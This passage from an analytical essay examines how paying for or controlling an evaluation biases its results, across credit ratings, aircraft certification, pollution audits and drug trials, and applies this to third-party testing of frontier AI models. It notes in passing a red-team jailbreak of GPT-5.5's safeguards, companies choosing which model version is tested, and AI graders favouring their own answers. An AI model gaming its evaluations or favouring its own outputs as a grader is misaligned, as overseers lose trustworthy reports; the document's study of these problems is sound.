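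Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a plan to stop banks from choosing who rated their securities. The bank would still pay, but an independent board made up mainly of investors would choose a qualified agency to give the first rating. Agencies with better records would eventually get more work. The Senate passed the plan by a large majority in 2010.

The final law weakened the Franken amendment. It required the SEC to study an assignment system and then adopt one unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better, but it set no deadline for the decision, as Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains. The SEC's study, published in December 2012, listed advantages and drawbacks without taking a side. All three big rating agencies opposed the plan, according to Carrier Management (2013), and an S&P representative warned that government assignment could slow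 markets and disrupt capital flows. As Ivey (2019) reported in *SEC Still Weighing Changes to Rating Service Pay*, the SEC still hadn't decided in December 2019 whether the issuer-pays model needed reform, and the delay left that model in place.

There are real objections to assigning raters. An agency that gets work automatically has less reason to improve, and a mediocre assignment board could reward agencies for agreeing with one another. Investors might also mistake an assigned rating for a government guarantee. To give agencies a reason to improve, Franken proposed assigning work by track record. That is sensible, but it takes years to find out which raters were right about rare defaults. White preferred to remove ratings from regulation altogether so that investors could choose their own advisers. Congress partly did this in 2010 when it ordered regulators to stop relying on ratings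 in their rules.

The SEC also tried the milder remedy of making issuers' data available to other rating agencies, so that they could publish unsolicited ratings and expose inflated ones. By the time of the study, this had produced one or two ratings. Access to the data achieved little because, as SEC commissioner Troy Paredes recognised, agencies are unlikely to win business from issuers by criticising them.

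### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft meets safety standards, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorised a unit within the company, and Boeing selected and managed the unit's members. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff.

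Members of the unit had a legal duty to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Congressional investigators later found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA. The FAA had also left much of the MCAS review to Boeing. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings triggered MCAS, killing 346 people.

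Delegating certification work to manufacturers has practical advantages. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. An advisory committee to the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle. Boeing had withheld important facts about MCAS from the FAA's own staff, so the crashes might still have happened if the FAA had employed every certifier.

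Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of the unit and give members an FAA adviser they can contact directly. It can fine people who interfere with members' work. It must also review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating decisions about them. In February 2024 a panel of experts found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation harder but had not ruled it out.

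In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This should at least let the FAA compare the problems Boeing's certifiers catch with those its own inspectors catch.

### Inspectors who work on site

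Other regulators send their own employees to work inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Most sites have at least two inspectors. The plant must give them an office and immediate access to the site, and they can enter the control room at any hour. They can normally stay at one site for no more than seven years.

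Plant owners pay for nearly all of this. The NRC bills them for inspectors' hours and charges annual fees, and the money goes to the US Treasury. Congress sets the NRC's budget. Owners must pay whatever they think of an inspector, but they have no say in who inspects their plants and can't have an inspector removed for being difficult.

Even so, the NRC has been lenient. In 2001 it suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering a shutdown by the end of the year, but it let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency allowed the delay in large part because it wanted to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

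Large US banks have resident examiners too, and Anthropic has compared METR's staff inside the company to these examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, employs its own examiners and funds itself by charging banks fees based largely on their size. It changes the lead examiner at a large bank about every five years. Senior examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they have recently overseen. Congress added that rule in 2004, after an examiner who had supervised Riggs Bank took a job there and the bank turned out to have serious money-laundering problems.

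Fees create a problem when banks can choose their regulator. Fees also funded the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, and one bank, Washington Mutual, paid more than a tenth of them. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched regulators from the Comptroller to this office in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008 after years of lax supervision, and Congress abolished the office soon afterwards.

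The New York Fed, the regional central bank that supervises many Wall Street firms, didn't depend on fees from Goldman Sachs. In 2011 it hired a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, to examine the firm, and she concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one recording, a senior colleague called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the examiners then raised the deal only gently with Goldman.

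The New York Fed said that it had dismissed Segarra because of her performance, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial. The recordings don't settle why she lost her job, but they support her description of a deferential culture. So does a 2009 study by David Beim, a finance professor whom the New York Fed had asked to find out why it had missed the financial crisis. Beim found that examiners deferred to banks and were afraid to contradict their bosses. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. At the New York Fed, it seems to have resulted from examiners' daily contact with Goldman's staff and from its own managers' dislike of confrontation, without any bribe or fee.

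### Who pays, chooses, dismisses and inspects

| Checker | Who pays | Who chooses | Who can dismiss | Who inspects the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen at Enron | Enron | Enron | Enron | Other accounting firms |
| Auditor of a US public company now | The company | The board's audit committee | The board's audit committee | PCAOB |
| Credit rating agency | The issuer | The issuer | The issuer | SEC |
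| Boeing certifier before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | FAA |
| Nuclear resident inspector | Plant owners, through fees | NRC | NRC | The NRC's inspector general |
| Examiner at a national bank | Banks, through fees | The Comptroller | The Comptroller | The Treasury's inspector general |

Industry money pays for every checker in the table, so the source of the money can't explain the difference between the good arrangements and the bad ones. Whether the company can stop paying matters much more. A nuclear plant can't, whereas a bank unhappy with its rating could take its next deal to another agency. Fees required by law can have a similar problem. A savings bank has to pay its regulator, but if it can change regulators, it can take its fees to the new one.

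Different parties can hold the power to choose an evaluator and the power to dismiss one. The Franken plan would have stopped issuers from choosing their first rater, so they could not have threatened to use another one next time. If a public body picked an AI evaluator but the AI company could end the contract after a harsh report, the evaluator would still have reason to hold back criticism. The power to dismiss can also influence individuals. Enron got rid of Carl Bass without firing Andersen, and Boeing's certifiers worried about their own careers rather than their unit's authorisation.

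Even when the company loses all these powers, the checker's own employer can still apply pressure, as Segarra found. Someone outside that employer therefore has to review the checker's work, and Deloitte's clean report on Andersen suggests that the reviewer shouldn't be another firm in the same business. The PCAOB was a better solution, but it is also open to pressure from above, because the SEC can replace its members at any time.

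## Do findings change when someone else picks and pays the auditor?

When Enron's audits and the mortgage ratings of the 2000s went wrong, the party being checked had chosen and paid the checker. Neither case shows what a checker chosen and paid by someone else would have found. Finding out requires changing that arrangement, preferably at random, and comparing the results. The best test so far took place at factories in western India.

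### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm couldn't serve one plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false readings. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

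Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
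- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

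Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under both systems. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| Plants | Auditor's figure | Back-check's figure | Falsely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired and paid their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29% |
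| Had an auditor assigned | 67% | 62% | 5% |

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust, auditors under the old rules placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors who invented readings presumably wanted them to pass without looking too good. They still invented some under the new rules, since they placed 39% of plants in that range and back-checks found 14%.

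Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a plant that had no say in hiring it. So better auditors drawn by better pay don't explain the result. Gujarat's problem was evidently the terms auditors worked under, more than a shortage of honest people.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants again. Plants under the new rules had cut it by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in their waste water. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power for more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but for fewer than 10% of those less than 50% above it. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the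 old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated cut shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The experiment doesn't show which of the four parts caused the change. With only 473 plants, the researchers couldn't test each part separately, so they introduced them all together. They also think the parts depend on one another. A central pool without random assignment would still let plants shop for a lenient auditor. Without back-checks to repeat the readings, an assigned auditor could still take bribes, and a higher fee wouldn't improve the audits.

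The bonuses may have affected what auditors reported. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. But every auditor of those plants became eligible for a bonus at the same time, so there was no random comparison group for the bonuses. The Gujarat results are not evidence that a central pool would work without back-checks.

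### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors for bond ratings to charging issuers in July 1974, while little else in the bond market changed. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with those of Moody's, which had begun charging issuers four years earlier. While investors still paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

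The sample covered corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond probably brought a higher fee or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

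The higher ratings may still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same period and argued that a contract with the issuer gives an agency more confidential information. The more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers did predict higher profits later, and after the change those agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. On this account, S&P had rated some companies too harshly because it knew too little about them. This might also explain the rise for weaker issuers, since a company that looks risky to outsiders gains most from sharing confidential information. The rise for bonds with higher fees is harder to explain this way.

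Both accounts could be partly right, since issuers may have bought some favour and also supplied some facts. The 1970s data may never show how much each mattered, because there were only two switches and Moody's and S&P each chose when to make theirs. The dispute matters for AI because evaluators also get much of their information from the company they evaluate. If they lost that access under a new payer, their reports might become less biased but also less accurate.

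Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors rely on these ratings, but they can still have a reason to want one that is too high, because rules often make them hold more capital against low-rated bonds. A better rating lets them earn the extra yield while holding less capital.

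An auditor's owners may also influence its findings. From 2001 to 2010, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which the two had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The bias grew with the size and length of the investment. Both agencies charged issuers by then, so checking who paid them would not have revealed the bias.

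### Factory inspections

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and underpaid wages. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. Comparing audits of the same factory, and adjusting for factors such as audit team size, they found 8% fewer recorded violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

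This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, perhaps because the factories had less power over their auditors. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that disliked its auditor's report couldn't easily look for a more lenient one. But the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because nobody back-checked the factory audits, and the auditors may have missed a great deal whoever paid. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits, at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified only weeks before.

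Auditors also recorded 4% fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before, as the accountants' idea of a familiarity threat would predict. The make-up of the team mattered about as much as who paid. Teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams with more training in audit skills also recorded more. An auditing company could therefore influence how many violations a report lists through its choice of staff, even if the fee stayed the same.

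Who paid for the audits was not randomly assigned. Managers interviewed by Short and colleagues gave no sign that brands made the better-run factories pay for their own audits, but something else may have changed at a factory when the payer did. The study also counts what auditors recorded, not what happened to the workers. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) found that whether codes of conduct and monitoring go together with better working conditions depends on the circumstances.

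### Drug trials

Medicine has by far the most data on how a test's results vary with who pays for it. The 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

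A reviewer using a standard checklist would have found nothing wrong with the sponsored studies. They did as well as the others on checks such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which drug.

The bias enters through choices that the checklist doesn't cover. Sismondo (2021) describes several in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Before a trial starts, a company can choose to compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, recruit patients who are likely to respond, or measure a change in the blood instead of survival. Merck used most of these methods in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. After the trial, the company's writers can present the data as favorably as possible. Cochrane found that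 conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

A company can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's files, which include unpublished trials. For newer antidepressants, the effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the regulator's files, so the published effect was about a fifth too large. For older drugs, the gap was 0.10, twice as large.

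*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies get better results because they pay to test drugs they expect to work. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Publication bias was an important factor, while observable features of the trials didn't explain the difference. Oostrom thinks registering trials in advance may help, because it leaves a record of trials that are never published.

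Clinical trials with mixed funding seem to favour the sponsor's product somewhat less often than trials funded only by industry. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 highly cited trials with industry funding and reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those with only industry funding, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Even 80% is high, but this may be partly because doctors cite trials more when the drug worked.

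Drug trials probably overstate the effect of payment alone, because the companies that pay for them usually control them too. Sismondo points out that companies spend 70–75% of their trial budgets on contract research firms and mostly design, analyse and write up the trials themselves or through subcontractors. If an outside auditor took a fee but kept control of the test, both the auditor and the client would have fewer opportunities to skew the results in the client's favour.

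### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Changing who pays is hard, so regulators often settle for telling the reader about the conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Some of the participants advised by the second group knew how their advisers were paid.

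Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with an incentive to push the guess up suggested an average of about $20 when the incentive was undisclosed and about $24 when the experimenters disclosed it. People who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than people who didn't know about it.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been fairly warned, or they may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect the other person to apply. Either could apply to an AI evaluator. When METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, readers had no way of knowing whether to discount the report, or by how much. However, the advisers in the experiment were playing a laboratory game and had no professional code to follow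 or reputation to protect.

In later experiments, disclosure did help under some conditions. In Church and Kuang's *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could pay to punish an adviser. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved.

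The timing of disclosure may therefore matter a good deal. A note in a finished report comes too late for the evaluator to address the conflict. If evaluators had to publish their staff's discussions about new jobs before an assessment began, they might assign someone without a conflict.

### What carries over to AI?

Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI evaluators. The effect probably has the same direction for them, since it appears among pollution auditors, factory inspectors and drug researchers, who have little else in common. Nobody can say how large it would be, because it ranges from 8% fewer violations in the factory audits to more than five times as many false passes in Gujarat, and AI evaluation differs from both.

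Back-checks would work well for some AI tests. These tests are easier to repeat than factory measurements because a stored copy of a model stays the same, while waste water can change in the ten days between an audit and a back-check. A second team could ask the same version of the model the same questions, with the same settings, enough times to average out the randomness in its answers. For an unreleased model, the company would have to allow this.

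Many of the most important findings are judgments rather than measurements of this kind, such as a conclusion that a model is unlikely to work against its developer, or that a company's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. If a second evaluator disagrees, there may be no measurement that shows who is right. Accuracy bonuses would then reward agreement with the back-checker, and evaluators might learn to report whatever they expected the back-checker to conclude. Bond ratings can at least be checked eventually, because the borrower either repays or defaults.

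Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample each year, and they all did much the same job. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, who specialise in different things, so a lottery might send a question about biological weapons to a group that studies scheming. If the regulator drew only from groups with the right skills, it might have just one or two to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a client works. That would suit AI, but it would also give auditors more time to become attached to the client.

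They also expect auditors to guard their reputations better in a market with few firms, but note that in recent American history this hasn't been enough without a regulator. In Gujarat, too, dirty plants cleaned up because the regulator read the audits and could cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI company may change little if none of its readers has that kind of power.

A direct copy of the experiment would also include too few audits to give a clear result. If there were six audits under each system and false passes occurred at Gujarat's rates, researchers would expect about two false passes in one group and none or one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

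A cheaper study could adapt Moore and colleagues' experiment on accountants, which varied only who had hired them. Researchers could give AI evaluators the same test logs and safety claim, tell half of them that the developer had commissioned the review and the other half that a government institute had, and compare the verdicts. This wouldn't capture evaluators' fear of losing access to the next model, and finding enough qualified people would take some effort. Alternatively, researchers could compare evaluators with different funders who have examined the same model on the same question, as Jiang and colleagues did with Moody's and S&P. One such comparison would prove very little, but a few dozen might begin to show which funding sources are associated with more favorable findings.

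## What goes wrong when the measured party controls the test?

Drug companies can get favourable results from an honestly run trial because they choose the rival drug, the patients and the outcome to measure. AI companies have similar choices when someone tests their models. The self-reference problem is the circularity of a party making these choices about its own measurement.

Suppose an AI company wants to show that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. It may control up to five parts of the test:

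- Criteria: what counts as help, and how much help would be too much.
- Sample: which version of the model the evaluator tests, and on which questions.
- Instrument: the test itself, including the person or software that grades the answers.
- Evidence: what else the evaluator may see and cite, as with the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic.
- Publication: whether and when readers see the result. Anthropic had the right to veto an October 2026 review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing.

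A company that controls the evidence and publication of its own evaluation affects what readers learn about a finding. The finding itself can be wrong if the company controls the criteria, sample or instrument, even when the evaluator has no ties to the company and reports every number accurately.

### Thresholds that companies write

The leading AI companies publish policies that define dangerous levels of ability and the precautions required at each level. The company usually sets these thresholds itself, decides how to test its models against them, and announces whether a model has crossed one.

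One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it requires that the models' overall abilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI automation be a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of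 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Anthropic's public sentence was also defensible given its central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the call was.

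A small change in method could have changed whether progress counted as having doubled. Anthropic measured it with its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Suppose a model's score now rises by 20 points a year. If the old rate was 10 points, progress has doubled, but if the company decides that the old rate was 11, progress is only 1.8 times as fast. METR's later assessment put the acceleration at about 1.9 times on its main measure, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, a company can get the answer it prefers from reasonable assumptions.

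By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the company had already met it.

An earlier review had found weaker evidence behind a similar judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer rule much out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and considered the evidence inadequate. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because the model had by then been in public use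 with no reports of it automating a key field of research.

Companies don't always judge themselves leniently. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR's reviews gave Anthropic some reason to be careful, because the company knew an outsider would read the private version. But METR could only say that it disagreed, while Anthropic decided whether its own threshold had been crossed.

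### The dispute over GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it judged both how dangerous the model was and whether its safeguards were good enough. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 did not reach that level in the model's system card, its published safety report. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, the model found promising flaws in widely used software but never produced a complete working attack.

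Britain's AISI also tested GPT-5.5, and in one of ten attempts the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI thought the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once it had access to their networks. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because OpenAI's threshold concerns well-defended targets. If the threshold had covered small businesses, GPT-5.5 would arguably have crossed it.

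AISI also found that the model kept doing better as it was allowed more computing, up to the limits AISI had set. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on the tester's budget. A company that runs its own tests sets that budget, and it has little commercial reason to keep spending until the model succeeds.

The argument over the release was mainly about safeguards. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a method that got round the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. An internal OpenAI group found them sufficient, and OpenAI reported that they blocked every serious jailbreak its outside testers had confirmed.

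In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objected that the public was relying on "a private company grading its own homework". Hashim accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, and made the same complaint about Anthropic and the other leading developers. The outside testing was useful, since OpenAI fixed its safeguards after AISI broke them, but OpenAI didn't have to wait for AISI to confirm the fix.

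In the system card's section on AI self-improvement, OpenAI states its conclusion about GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model. The sentence is presumably left over from an earlier card. An outside auditor who had to sign the document would probably have caught this small error.

OpenAI can fairly reply that few accepted thresholds exist outside the companies and that its staff know the model best. It made the same kind of judgement in July, when it placed its GPT-5.6 models below the Critical level for hacking and below the High level for self-improvement.

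### Choosing the best of many results

Even when a company doesn't run the test, it can get a flattering result by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. This is like shopping for a favorable audit opinion, except that the company chooses among versions of its model instead of among auditors.

The best-known example comes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models publicly by having users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

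Choosing the best score inflates it even when every version is equally good. Suppose there are ten such versions, and each one's score is its true level plus random noise from a normal distribution. The chance that a single score falls less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true level is about 93.3%. The chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. So about half the time, the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

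| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |

If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 10 rating points, a company that tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best score will, on average, advertise a score about 15 points too high. This happens even if nobody falsifies a vote and every published score is a real result.

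Versions usually differ in quality too, so some of the gain is real. If true quality varies between versions as much as the noise does, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average version, and about 11 of those points will reflect a better model. Singh and colleagues estimated in a simulation that picking the best of ten versions could raise the top score by about 100 points. They accept private testing because it helps companies improve their models, but they want LMArena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. By the arithmetic above, a limit of three would cut the inflation from noise almost in half. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the rest.

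Popular leaderboards also give companies practice material. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's contests. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that models may become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. If so, a high score would partly measure familiarity with the site's users.

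Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* disclosed that they work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on LMArena. They began investigating because they thought the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. LMArena disputed some of their findings and said any company could submit more models. But a small developer can't make 27 versions as cheaply as Meta can, so an equal right to submit still favours the biggest companies.

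The same selection could distort a safety test, where the company would want a low score. The company could test ten late versions of a model for dangerous knowledge and send the evaluator the one that scored lowest. Apollo Research and AISI both tested what OpenAI called a "representative" version of GPT-5.5. That description may well have been accurate, but OpenAI decided which version was representative.

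### Who owns the exam?

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and the public learned around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI apologised for not being more open.

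According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. No one has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing test problems without training on them, for example by choosing whichever version of a model does better on similar questions. To check for an unfair advantage, Epoch AI was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

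When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove that the earlier score was dishonest, because OpenAI had probably let the model use more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the released o3 wasn't the model OpenAI had demonstrated in December. But OpenAI had run the first test itself, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap each difference explained.

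Keeping a test secret helps keep it out of training data, but it also prevents readers from judging the questions. They have to trust the organization that holds the test, so it matters more than usual whether that organization has sold a copy to a developer whose models the test is used to evaluate.

### AI models as graders

Companies and evaluators often use AI models to grade other models, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, but a grader may favour its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models could often tell their own summaries from those written by other models or people. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries grew.

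An AI grader may score its own answers higher because they are better, which isn't bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues allowed for this in *Play Favorites* (2025) by comparing nine AI graders with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. Some graders, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still gave their own answers higher scores than the quality justified. They also favoured other models from the same family, so an AI company doesn't solve the problem by having one of its older models grade its newest.

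*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when a strong model had answered a question wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Having the model reason at length before grading reduced this bias. In a safety test, the remaining bias would matter most in cases the model misunderstands, where an evaluator most needs a second opinion.

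Asking more questions doesn't remove this kind of bias. Suppose two models are equally good, but the grader picks the one related to it 55% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, that model's lead is more than three standard errors, so it looks like a solid finding, and after 10,000 it looks even more solid. The evaluator needs a different grader, or people who mark a random sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

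OpenAI also uses one of its own models to check GPT-5.5's riskier answers about hacking and block the worst. The research on self-preference mostly concerns the quality of answers, so it may not apply to judgements of danger. An outside evaluator could test this fairly easily by having an unrelated model judge the same answers.

### When the tested system isn't the one in use

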